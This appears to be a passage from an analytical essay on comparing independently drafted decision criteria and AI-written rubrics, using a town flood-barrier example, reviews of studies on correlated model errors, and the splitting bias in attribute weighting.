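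*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 100 items about why pupils go wrong in mathematics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human readers. Taking the majority vote of the three models did not improve agreement with the humans.

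### Shared omissions and shared values

These studies mostly measure errors on questions with known answers or human labels. With drafts, the concern is shared omissions and values. Nobody can score omissions in the same way, because a public decision has no complete list of concerns, and questions of value may have no correct answer. If five models each give wildlife a weight of 10 percent, they may badly misrepresent the range of opinion in the town without having made a mistake. So the figure of 2.18 does not carry over to nine drafters, whose effective number could be higher or lower.

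Two studies have directly measured how similar models' values are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly models prefer one outcome to another and found that these preferences become more alike as models get larger. It proposes overlapping training data as the cause but does not test this. *Value Portrait* (2025) also found similar value profiles across models, with a few exceptions.

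In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models gave the same answer 74 percent of the time. Pairs from the same developer agreed only slightly more often (77 percent) than pairs from different developers (72 percent). However, the benchmark tests how models infer a person's values from that person's choices, and the values they infer may differ from those they would put into a draft.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) is closer to drafting because the models wrote freely, repeatedly rewriting their own instructions across 54 runs. Three values appeared in every model and two more in only some. Claude models treated safety as an operating limit, while GPT and Grok models adopted it as a value. If that carries over to drafts, one model might make safety a veto and another a weighted criterion, and comparing their drafts would reveal the difference.

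*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) is the closest study for criteria. Five models, all now old, wrote criteria for judging text in four datasets that already had human criteria. When they saw only the task description, 67 to 92 percent of each model's distinct criteria matched one on the human list. Most of what the models wrote was therefore sensible, but we can't tell from this which human criteria they missed or whether they all missed the same ones. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues cites a test on 1,147 hard comparisons in which AI judges were on average 27 percent more accurate with rubrics from human annotators than with model-written ones. According to the survey, more computation does not fix the problem. The test suggests a weakness in model-written rubrics, but it does not show whether different models leave out the same criteria.

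*DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed American regulations with those that people and organizations submitted, which gives limited evidence of whose concerns models leave out. The AI-written comments tended to agree with the median commenter, who does not make labor groups' safety demands. Models can also add concerns, since more than half of their points were on topic but matched nothing in the real comments retrieved for comparison. A language model did the matching, and other models often gave different answers about which points conflicted.

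None of these studies measures how often several models, drafting separately, all leave out the same concern. Researchers could measure this using past decisions whose consequences are now known. They would list the concerns that turned out to matter, have each model draft a decomposition from the information available at the time, and count the concerns that every draft missed. They would need obscure cases, because a model trained on accounts of a famous failure could use hindsight to identify what went wrong.

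### Drafters from different developers

Using several models is better than running one model several times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from two different models. By the formula, five runs of one model are equivalent to 1.1 to 1.3 independent drafters, and five different models to 1.5 to 2.0.

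Choosing models from different developers adds less independence than one might hope. In the same study, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than other models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers gave an effective number of 1.93, slightly below the 2.1 that the formula gives for seven judges of average similarity.

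Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the models' internal states another way, that share rose slightly. How often two models fail together also depends on each model's own error rate, so replacing one with a less similar but weaker model can cancel the benefit.

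A town could instead measure the differences itself. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Responses that share a lot of structure compress well as a pair. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key, so a town could use it to choose drafters.

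### Human drafters with opposed interests

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the AI judges. The comparison somewhat overstates how independent people are. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred instead of following ten individuals, which removes the effect of any habits that one person carries from item to item.

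How much adding a person helps depends on how much their errors differ from the models' errors. Suppose four models have error correlations of 0.4 with one another. Together they are equivalent to 1.8 independent drafters, and adding a fifth model like them raises this to 1.9. Adding instead a person whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the models raises it to 2.4.

Drafters with opposed interests could do better still. The barrier's builder has a reason to leave out downstream damage, while a downstream farmer has a reason to put it first. If one drafter tends to include what the other omits, the correlation is negative, and the formula gives the pair an effective number above two. At a correlation of −0.2, it is 2.5. No study has measured this for drafts, but the reasoning seems sound as long as the drafters really are opposed. A builder and a shop owner who both want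 the barrier may leave out the same things.

### A drafter told to find what the others left out

The last remedy is to give one more drafter the others' drafts, only after those drafts are final, and ask what is missing. Because this drafter has seen the others' work, its agreement with them adds no support for their drafts.

An instruction to "find the gaps" is probably too vague. In the merger study by Karkehabadi and colleagues, the useful new searches each had a definite starting point. One went through the contracts provision by provision, and another checked whether the final analysis reflected each stated fact. For the barrier, the extra drafter could follow the water downstream and list everyone it reaches, then go through the barrier's life decade by decade. All the searches in the merger study used the same model, so the extra drafter need not be a different model.

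To be useful, whatever the extra drafter finds must also remain after editing. On four test tasks, the combined searches covered 88 percent of the experts' criteria, but the list was far too long to use. Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the criteria by how closely each resembled others on the list, and the top 60 covered only 35 percent. A better choice of 60 from the same list would have covered all 88 percent. Ranking by similarity favors criteria that recur across drafts, and it can push a concern that only one drafter raised to the bottom.

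## Comparing the drafts step by step

Once the drafts are final, someone who wrote none of them can compare them in six steps:

1. Match the criteria that mean the same thing.
2. List the criteria that appear in only some of the drafts.
3. Group all the criteria under common concerns, such as cost or safety.
4. Add up the weight that each draft gives each concern.
5. Score the same options under every draft, using one shared set of factual answers.
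6. Where the verdicts differ, swap one choice at a time between the drafts until you find what causes the reversal.

The adding and swapping are arithmetic that a spreadsheet can do. Matching and grouping take judgment, and a mistake in either can hide the differences that the comparison should reveal.

### Two drafts that disagree about the flood barrier

Suppose the town is choosing between the flood barrier and grants that help households move off the floodplain. Draft A has three criteria of equal weight: flood protection, cost, and fairness to residents downstream. Draft B has five criteria of equal weight: flood protection for homes, flood protection for businesses, flood protection for roads, cost, and fairness to residents downstream.

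Everyone agrees on the answers. The barrier protects homes, businesses and roads, but it costs too much and harms people downstream. The grants are affordable and harm nobody downstream, but they leave most of the town unprotected.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of protection | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Weight of cost | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Weight of fairness downstream | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Barrier's score | 1/3 | 3/5 |
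| Grants' score | 2/3 | 2/5 |

Draft A favors the grants and draft B favors the barrier. Someone who read the two lists side by side could easily miss the disagreement, since they cover the same ground and both use equal weights. The totals make it obvious: splitting protection into three criteria raised its weight from 33 to 60 percent. If a drafter splits protection into $m$ equal criteria and leaves the other two alone, its total weight is

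$$W_{\text{protection}} = \frac{m}{m+2}$$

With two protection criteria the options tie, and with three the barrier wins.

We can check that the extra weight caused the reversal by keeping draft B's five criteria but limiting protection to draft A's total of one third, so that homes, businesses and roads get 1/9 each. The barrier then scores 1/3 and the grants 2/3, as in draft A, so the more detailed questions did not cause the reversal by themselves.

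With thirty criteria it is less obvious which choice to swap first. *Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2022) describes a useful kind of bookkeeping, which records how much each attribute contributes to an option's total at every level of a hierarchy. The same can be done for the barrier's lead over the grants:

- In draft A, protection adds 1/3 to the lead, while cost and fairness subtract 1/3 each, so the barrier trails by 1/3.
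- In draft B, protection adds 3/5, while cost and fairness subtract 1/5 each, so the barrier leads by 1/5.

Protection's contribution changes the most between the drafts, which makes it the natural place to start.

Sometimes no single swap reverses the verdict. For example, a draft C that weighs homes, businesses and cost equally would give the barrier 2/3, the opposite of draft A's verdict. Draft C splits protection into homes and businesses, and it leaves out fairness. Making only one of these changes to draft A produces a tie, two criteria against two if protection is split and one against one if fairness is dropped. The barrier wins only with both changes, so the reversal can't be attributed to either one alone.

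If single swaps fail, the next step is to try pairs. Two drafts that differ in $d$ yes-or-no choices allow $2^d$ combinations, which is only 32 for five choices, so software can compute them all. Baselines, horizons and standing can be swapped the same way, though this may require figures that nobody has collected yet.

### Keeping the factual answers fixed

Someone should answer each distinct question once and use that answer for every draft. This is harder when one draft has a broad question and another has several narrow ones. Suppose the barrier protects homes and businesses but leaves the main road under water. It meets two of the three protection criteria in Draft B, which adds 2/5 to its score. Draft A has only a general question about protection, which adds 1/3 for a yes, nothing for a no, or 2/9 with partial credit for two parts out of three.

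The evaluator should answer the narrow questions first, then choose a rule for combining those answers into a broad one. For example, an option might pass if it protects at least two of the three. The same rule has to apply to every option. The rule is also a structuring choice, so it belongs on the list of choices to swap.

Drafts that use numerical scores also involve a choice of scale. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that a ranking can depend on the scoring scales even with the same weights. Suppose cost and protection each have half the weight. The barrier scores 70 for protection and costs 100 million, while the grants score 40 and cost 80 million.

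| How the draft scores cost | Barrier's cost score | Grants' cost score | Barrier's total | Grants' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest option gets 100, dearest gets 0 | 0 | 100 | 35 | 70 |
| Spending nothing gets 100, spending 200 million gets 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Both scales are valid, but a weight of one half means something different on each because it applies to a difference of 20 million on the first and 200 million on the second.

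People who set weights don't always think about how large a difference each weight applies to. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, mention a wind farm case in which one stakeholder gave a single point of public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a 117 million euro difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant it, but anyone comparing drafts should ask whether a weight like that is intended.

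### Matching criteria and measuring coverage

Coverage measures show how much of one draft is missing from another. Let $s(a,b)$ be the similarity of two criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\tau$ be the threshold above which they count as a match. The share of draft A's criteria that are missing from draft B is then

$$M(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of criteria } a \text{ in } A \text{ whose best match in } B \text{ has } s(a,b) < \tau}{\text{number of criteria in } A}$$

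Comparing drafts A and B requires both the share of A's criteria that are missing from B and the share of B's criteria that are missing from A. If A has six criteria and B has the same six plus 34 more, none of A's criteria are missing from B, but 85 percent of B's are missing from A. Computing both shares by weight also helps, since a missing criterion with a weight of 40 percent matters more than one with a weight of 2 percent.

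In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) uses the same two measures to compare a language model's rubrics with human ones, and calls them "missed" and "hallucinated" criteria. Those names fit when the human rubric is the standard. Neither of two independent drafts is the standard, and a criterion found in only one may be the most valuable item in either.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. When Dhole asked the open model Qwen3-14B to write rubrics without examples, 8.7 percent of its criteria had no human counterpart at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, 55.7 percent of the same criteria had none. A report that two drafts "cover 90 percent of the same ground" therefore means little unless the reader also knows how strict the matching was.

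A strict matcher finds that no single criterion in draft B means the same as "protection" in draft A, so it counts a third of draft A as missing from B and three-fifths of draft B as missing from A. A lenient matcher pairs "protection" with B's criteria for homes, businesses and roads and finds nothing missing in either direction. The lenient result is reasonable, but the drafts still lead to opposite verdicts because they give protection different weights. Coverage measures can reveal a missing concern, but they don't detect this kind of difference.

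A lenient match can also hide a disagreement about values. "Does the plan protect people from flooding?" and "Does the plan protect the town's residents from flooding?" look nearly identical, but only the first counts flooding that harms people downstream. If the matcher merges them, the most important difference between the two drafts is lost before anyone adds up the weights.

One of Dhole's examples shows how criteria on the same topic can conflict. A woman in labor at a rural health post that cannot perform surgery asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards advice on massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. The model's rubric has a criterion against suggesting any home management of complications without professional care. Both concern self-help in an emergency, but the model's criterion apparently rules out the massage advice that the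 physicians' rubric rewards.

Five of the ten criteria in the model's rubric also have the wrong sign. For example, the criterion that begins "Avoids suggesting any home management" is worth −5 points, so an AI judge that followed it literally would penalize the caution that the criterion was presumably meant to reward. Whoever matches the criteria should therefore compare their signs as well as their wording.

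One precaution is to match the drafts twice, once strictly and once leniently, and have a person read the pairs of steps that match only under the lenient standard. A language model that wrote one of the drafts should not do the matching.

### Adding up the weight of each concern

The total weight of a concern $g$ in a draft is the sum of the weights of its criteria:

$$W_g = \sum_{i \in g} w_i$$

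When a rubric has negative points, the number to add up for each item is the difference in score between doing it and not doing it. Dhole found that giving the model rubrics for similar questions as examples improved coverage but produced more near-duplicates, typically pairs in which one criterion rewarded something and another penalized its absence. In the childbirth example, a response gains 10 points for telling the woman to seek an urgent transfer and loses 10 for failing to stress it, a difference of 20 points.

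Totals also show how much influence small criteria have together. Marttunen and colleagues found three real evaluations, with 17 to 27 criteria each, in which the five to eight least important criteria together weighed as much as the most important one. They advise drafters to consider simplifying any list of more than 15 criteria.

Grouping can also hide differences. If the person comparing the drafts puts fairness downstream under "protection", because it also concerns keeping people dry, protection's total rises to 2/3 in draft A and 4/5 in draft B, and both drafts seem to be mostly about protection. Letting each drafter state which concern a criterion serves, and trying a second grouping where they disagree, is safer.

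### How the layout of a list changes people's weights

Drafters who set their own weights could compensate for a split by giving each part less weight, but experiments show that people often don't reduce the weights enough. Decision analysts call this the splitting bias.

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people assign weights in value trees, diagrams that branch from broad objectives into specific attributes. Each tree had three objectives and three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues think spelling out an attribute makes people notice it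 and keep it in mind.

Marttunen and colleagues reviewed this experiment and four others on the splitting bias, and splitting changed the weights in all five. Telling people to avoid the bias did not reliably prevent it.

*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) reports the most worrying result for public decisions, from a real case about regulating a system of lakes and rivers. Most of the university students avoided the bias, perhaps because some treated the task as a calculation exercise. Nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in the group, much as it does with the equal weights in drafts A and B.

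Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Such averages tend towards equal weights even if nobody's own weights are equal. Suppose three people each give 80 percent of the weight to a different one of draft A's three concerns and 10 percent to each of the other two. The average weight for each concern is then one third.

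*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) reports that participants, on average, gave a branch about half the total weight when they judged it as a whole, but 64 percent when they judged its four parts. One participant gave it 77 percent as a whole and 79 percent in parts, showing almost no bias.

The objection is correct but does not invalidate the earlier findings. If the same people weight both versions of a tree, the average can change only if at least one person's weights change. The average does not show how many people's weights changed, or whether some changed in the opposite direction. Pöyhönen's own experiment found that individuals were biased too, and that splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight, depending on the person and the tree.

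Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers mainly to rank attributes. In one weighting method, they start by giving 10 points to the least important attribute and might continue with 20, 40 and 70. In another, they start by giving 100 points to the most important, and the same people might continue with 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the most important attribute gets 50 percent of the weight with the first method and 29 percent with the second.

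This habit can produce a large splitting bias. Suppose a resident cares least about protection and rates cost 100, fairness 90 and protection 80. Protection gets 80 of 270 points, or 30 percent. Draft B splits protection into homes, businesses and roads. With this list, the resident again goes down in steps of ten, rating cost 100, fairness 90, homes 80, businesses 70 and roads 60. Protection now gets 210 of 400 points, or 53 percent, even though the resident rated its three parts lowest.

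These experiments tested people, not language models. To test whether an AI drafter has the same bias, one can give it draft A's list and draft B's list in separate sessions, ask for weights, and compare the total weight it gives to protection in each.

### Estimating and correcting the bias

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, developed a model for estimating the bias and removing it from the weights. They suppose that people start with equal weights for everything in a group of criteria, then adjust towards what they really care about, but not far enough. The simplest equation that expresses this idea is

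$$w_i = \frac{1-\lambda}{n} + \lambda v_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the person states, $v_i$ is the weight they would give without the bias, and $n$ is the number of criteria they weight together. The number $\lambda$ shows how far they adjust: 1 means all the way, and 0 means that they leave the weights equal. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, use a similar mixture to describe how experts state probabilities. Solving the equation for $v_i$ gives the corrected weight:

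$$v_i = \frac{w_i - (1-\lambda)/n}{\lambda}$$

One set of weights is not enough to find $\lambda$, but two sets from the same person can be. Suppose a resident weights draft A's three criteria and, later, draft B's five. Let $p$ be the weight that protection would get without the bias. The equation predicts these totals for protection:

$$W_A = \frac{1-\lambda}{3} + \lambda p, \qquad W_B = \frac{3(1-\lambda)}{5} + \lambda p$$

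Subtracting the first from the second removes $p$:

$$W_B - W_A = \frac{4}{15}(1-\lambda)$$

If the resident gives protection 40 percent on the short list and 52 percent on the long one, the difference is 0.12. Then $1-\lambda$ is 0.45 and $\lambda$ is 0.55. The corrected weight is (0.40 − 0.15)/0.55, or about 45 percent, and the long list gives the same result. The barrier would win 52 to 48 with the stated weights from the long list, but it loses 45 to 55 with the corrected ones.

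Jacobi and Hobbs tested their own model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee did this twice, once with all the attributes together and once group by group. The results supported the idea that people tend towards equal weights.

The correction assumes that $\lambda$ is the same for both lists and that the person learned nothing from the longer list. If seeing "roads" reminded the resident that a flood would cut off the hospital, some of the extra weight reflects better judgment, and the correction would wrongly remove it. As Marttunen and colleagues note, when two methods give different weights, nobody can tell which are closer to the person's real opinion. The correction also fails when $\lambda$ is close to 0, as it may have been for many of the lake residents, because weights that follow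 the layout contain almost no information about what someone values.

### Weighting the concerns first

A simpler remedy is for drafters to weight the broad concerns first and then divide each concern's weight among its parts. Protection then starts with a third of the total weight, however many parts it has. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five weighting methods on 146 students choosing a form of public transport. With all five methods, grouping the criteria this way reduced the tendency to give equal weights.

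But this approach can cause the opposite problem. Marttunen and colleagues analyzed 61 real evaluations of environmental and energy questions, most of which used it. They looked at 103 sets of weights from trees with branches of unequal size. In 71 percent, criteria in the smallest branch had more weight on average than those in the largest. In about a third, the two branches had nearly equal total weights, regardless of how many criteria each contained.

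Marttunen and colleagues call this asymmetry bias. A drafter who considers homes, businesses, roads, cost and fairness equally important should give protection, which covers the first three, 60 percent of the weight, but may give it a third after seeing only the three broad concerns. The figures do not prove that the weights were wrong, since people may put an important concern on a branch of its own.

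*Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists the pull towards equal weights among the biases that are hard to correct. In the same data, Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of this pull among the broad concerns, whose highest weight averaged 0.43 and lowest 0.15. This suggests that the pull is weaker in real evaluations than in some experiments. It does not refute Jacobi and Hobbs, because people could start from equal weights and still end up with quite unequal ones.

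Since each approach has its own bias, the best check is to show drafters both levels. Draft B's author should hear that protection has 60 percent of the weight in total and say whether that was intended. If not, and the author reduces it to a third, the next question is whether cost should count three times as much as homes. A drafter who answers both questions with reasons has at least chosen the weight deliberately. Marttunen and colleagues recommend such consistency checks across branches.

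### Wording, factual errors and value choices

Each remaining difference needs its own treatment, because the two drafts may say the same thing in different words, one drafter may have a fact wrong, or the drafters may want different things.

Two drafts may word the same criterion differently. One way to check is to look for an option that would pass one version and fail the other. Nobody is likely to find one for "prevents homes from flooding" and "keeps floodwater out of homes", so those can be merged. "Fits this year's budget" and "is affordable for the town" are different criteria, because a barrier built on credit could pass the first and fail the second.

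When drafts may differ because of a factual error, whoever compares them can ask each drafter what finding would make them change their draft, and then check it. For example, if one drafter left out the people downstream because they believed the river reached the sea just below the town, a map can show whether that is true.

The person comparing the drafts can test whether a difference is about values by asking the drafters to assume that they agree on every relevant fact and letting them read each other's reasons. If one would still count only the town's taxpayers and the other would count everyone along the river, they disagree about values. More research will not resolve that, so the choice should go to whoever has the authority to make it.

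A language model may add whatever someone suggests, so its agreement needs an extra check before anyone treats it as a correction. One can also suggest a pointless criterion, such as whether the barrier's name is easy to spell. If the model adds that too, its addition of the people downstream is little evidence of a real correction.

Many differences are partly factual and partly about values. Suppose a shop owner gives wildlife a weight of 5 percent and a farmer gives it 30 percent. The shop owner expects the marsh to recover within a few years, and the farmer does not. When asked to assume that it never recovers, the shop owner raises the weight to 15 percent. So 10 of the 25 points of difference come from a disagreement about the marsh, which an ecologist might resolve, and the other 15 come from how much each person cares about wildlife.

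## What experiments with separately written AI rubrics found

Comparing drafts is worthwhile only if separately written drafts lead to different verdicts and the differences reflect more than chance. Several 2026 experiments offer evidence on this, all using rubrics for judging AI output such as stories, summaries and chatbot answers. The verdicts depended heavily on the rubric, but nobody has yet shown how much of the difference comes from values.

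### Three AI judges and 100 writing tasks

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) report the experiment closest to the safeguard, run at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Three AI judges from rival developers (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored texts by other language models for 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks included a Gothic horror story, a patent document and a product page for expensive furniture. To test how much a shared rubric matters, they used the texts of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and varied what the judges had in common.

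In the condition with nothing shared, each judge independently wrote down background knowledge about the type of text and listed its own possible biases, such as favoring a confident tone. It then wrote a five-dimension rubric for the task and scored the text on each dimension. For the horror story, one dimension was "Restraint in Revelation", whereas the benchmark's ordinary rubric included criteria such as "Suspense" and "Grammar".

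| What the judges shared | Agreement on DeepSeek-R1's texts | Agreement on Qwen3-235B's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five dimensions | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| A fixed set of rubrics, reused in every run | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Each figure is the average correlation between two judges' scores, except in the third row, which covers only Gemini and GPT. A correlation of 1 means the two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly from text to text, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

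Agreement between the judges more than doubled when they shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), even though they still wrote their own scoring criteria under them. Sharing a complete rubric added almost nothing. Agreement between Gemini and GPT went from 0.59 to 0.61 on DeepSeek-R1's texts and from 0.68 to 0.65 on Qwen's. With the fixed rubrics, it fell to 0.42 and 0.31, even though both judges agreed fairly well with Claude.

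Judges with the same rubric therefore still disagreed a good deal about how to apply it. The low figures in the first row, such as 0.22, reflect differences in judging as well as in drafting, because each judge there wrote a rubric and then applied it. The comparison procedure avoids this problem by using one set of factual answers for every draft. The experiment would have come closer to that procedure if a single judge had applied all three rubrics.

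### How the 62 percent figure arises

Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for about 62 percent of the agreement between judges. They don't write out the calculation, but the averages over the two models reproduce it. Agreement was 0.239 with nothing shared and 0.623 with shared names:

$$\frac{0.623 - 0.239}{0.623} \approx 0.62$$

This calculation loosely treats correlations as amounts that can be subtracted and divided. The square of a correlation has a clearer meaning because it is the share of the variation in one judge's scores that another judge's scores can predict. It rises from 0.06 to 0.39, and using these squared values in the same calculation gives 85 percent.

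More seriously, another table in the paper gives much higher agreement, 0.43 and 0.53, for what seems to be the same separate-rubric condition. With those starting figures and the same end point, the 62 percent becomes 23 percent.

Song and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of numbers. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, does not seem to explain the gap. At the three temperatures they give averages for, agreement with separate rubrics was 0.52, 0.43 and 0.38, all well above 0.22.

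The method of calculation might explain it. The paper describes two ways of computing a correlation. One first averages each text's scores over the five criteria, and the other compares the scores criterion by criterion. The second makes little sense for separate rubrics, because Claude's first criterion might concern dread while Gemini's first concerns grammar. Giving the judges the same five criterion names would then raise the correlation just by matching up similar criteria. Song and colleagues don't say which method produced the lower figures, so this is a guess, but if it is right, much of the 62 percent is an artifact of the calculation.

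The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even by the higher figures, judges agreed less when they used separate rubrics than when they used the benchmark's shared ones, which gave agreement of 0.64 and 0.67.

### Changing only the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge fixed and changed only the rubric, which isolates the effect of drafting much better. This is the test on 1,147 hard comparisons that the rubric survey cites, and the survey's gap of 27 is in percentage points. Each comparison has an instruction, two responses and a record of which response people preferred. The judge DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred response 39 percent of the time without a rubric, 58 percent with a rubric it wrote itself and 85 percent with one from human annotators. Across the seven models tested this way, human rubrics added 22 to 28 points over the models'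 own.

Human evaluators also did badly with rubrics that Gemini had written. In a check on 100 random cases, they were right only 61 percent of the time with those rubrics, compared with 92 percent with the human rubrics. Since they made 39 errors with Gemini's rubrics and 8 with the human ones, the verdict must have differed in between 31 and 47 cases. A few verdicts might have changed anyway, because people don't always judge the same pair the same way twice, but a gap this large is strong evidence that changing the rubric alone can reverse verdicts.

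One instruction reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so under the model's rubric a response that assumes 3 percent and calculates the savings wins. Each verdict follows correctly from its rubric.

These rates would be lower for ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is probably why DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than guessing without a rubric.

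Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria. The matching was strict, so a broader version of a human criterion counted as a miss. Sampling more rubrics from the same model did not help. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0 percent of the time with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8 percent with 32.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to models' failure to grasp what people consider important. That is plausible, but their human rubrics don't show how much people differ. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only what both supported and removing anything subjective. This produced a good answer key but discarded the differences that a comparison of drafts is meant to reveal. It would help to know how accurate evaluators are with one annotator's unmerged draft. If they were right only 75 percent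 of the time, for example, much of the gap would be due to the merging and review rather than to a difference between models and people.

### A rubric in another model's hands

Siro and colleagues, who call their framework GER-Eval, found that older models wrote criteria that mostly matched human ones. They also tested whether one model can use another's rubric.

Each model first applied its own rubric twice, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.95, with a median of about 0.7. Other models then applied rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama. On everyday dialogue, the correlations between models' scores were usually above 0.6, though much lower for humor and politeness. On summaries of biomedical papers, most were below 0.3 and some were negative.

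Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that model-written rubrics "fragment significantly across models", and therefore that nobody should write a rubric with one model and use it with all of them. That fits the biomedical results but is too strong for the dialogue results. The models compared here were also given the same rubric, so the low figures show that they applied it differently, not that they would have drafted different ones.

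The most likely cause is that the models knew too little about biomedicine. When they scored biomedical summaries with the human rubric, their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30. They apparently could not tell a good biomedical summary from a bad one, whichever rubric they used. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are about two years old, and current models know far more about biomedicine, so the experiment needs repeating with current models before anyone relies on its results.

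### Values, knowledge or noise

Suppose a model's draft of the flood barrier question omits the people downstream while other models' drafts include them. The cause may be a difference in values or a missing fact, as with human drafters. It may also be chance, since the same model might mention the people downstream in only four drafts out of ten.

Song and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain their results, because noise would have lowered agreement in every subject. When judges used separate, knowledge-based rubrics instead of the benchmark's shared ones, the correlation between judges rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing but fell by 0.06 for literature. The researchers attribute the increases to professional standards in those two fields, since judges who recall the same standards agree more. They think literature has no such standards, so thinking harder reveals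 differences in the judges' tastes.

Judges who wrote their own rubrics agreed more than judges who shared one, which is hard to explain unless the knowledge they recalled helped. This supports the view that missing knowledge causes some disagreement in fields with settled standards.

The fall of 0.06 in literature is much weaker evidence of different values, because it could easily be chance. Each subject had only 12 to 19 tasks, and with 15 tasks, a single correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2. Averaging over several pairs of judges reduces the error somewhat.

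Noise may also affect some subjects more than others. If a field has a standard list of requirements, a model will probably write much the same rubric every time. If it has no such list, the criteria may vary from run to run without reflecting any stable preference. Such noise would likely also produce the pattern that Song and colleagues found.

Two other results make the pattern harder to trust. At the same temperature, overall agreement fell by 0.18, although it fell by no more than 0.06 in any of the five subjects the paper describes. This can happen to a correlation over all subjects if their average scores differ, but the paper doesn't show that they do. The effect of language was also inconsistent, because agreement rose in English and fell in Chinese on DeepSeek-R1's texts but did the reverse on Qwen's. Song and colleagues suggest that models recall knowledge better in the language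 that dominates their training, but the same three judges scored both sets of texts, so the judges' knowledge of English and Chinese cannot explain the reversal.

Individual cases show that the judges disagreed for different reasons. Gemini gave a patent document 10 out of 10 for its "credible and specific details", while GPT gave it 3.2 because it misused a concept from cryptography. Whether the concept was misused is a question of fact that an expert could settle. In another case, a model submitted a detailed outline instead of the required story. Gemini gave it 9.7 for its themes, and Claude gave it 3.0 because it was not a story. Both judges could recognize the text as an outline, so they disagreed about how much that failure should count.

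### Repeated drafts by the same drafter

Separating noise from stable differences requires each drafter to write several drafts for the same question without seeing the earlier ones. Suppose model A gives flood protection 30 percent of the weight and model B gives it 50 percent. The council asks each for two more drafts. If A now gives 40 and 50 percent and B gives 30 and 40, both average 40, and the apparent disagreement was noise. If A gives 28 and 32 percent and B gives 48 and 52, the models have a stable difference of about 20 points.

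The general version compares two averages. Let $D_{\text{within}}$ be the average squared difference between two drafts by the same drafter, and $D_{\text{between}}$ the average squared difference between drafts by different drafters. Suppose that each weight is the sum of a common average, a stable lean that belongs to the drafter (with variance $\sigma_b^2$ across drafters) and random variation from draft to draft (with variance $\sigma_e^2$). Then on average

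$$D_{\text{within}} = 2\sigma_e^2, \qquad D_{\text{between}} = 2\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_b^2$$

and the share of the disagreement that comes from stable differences is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{within}}}{D_{\text{between}}}$$

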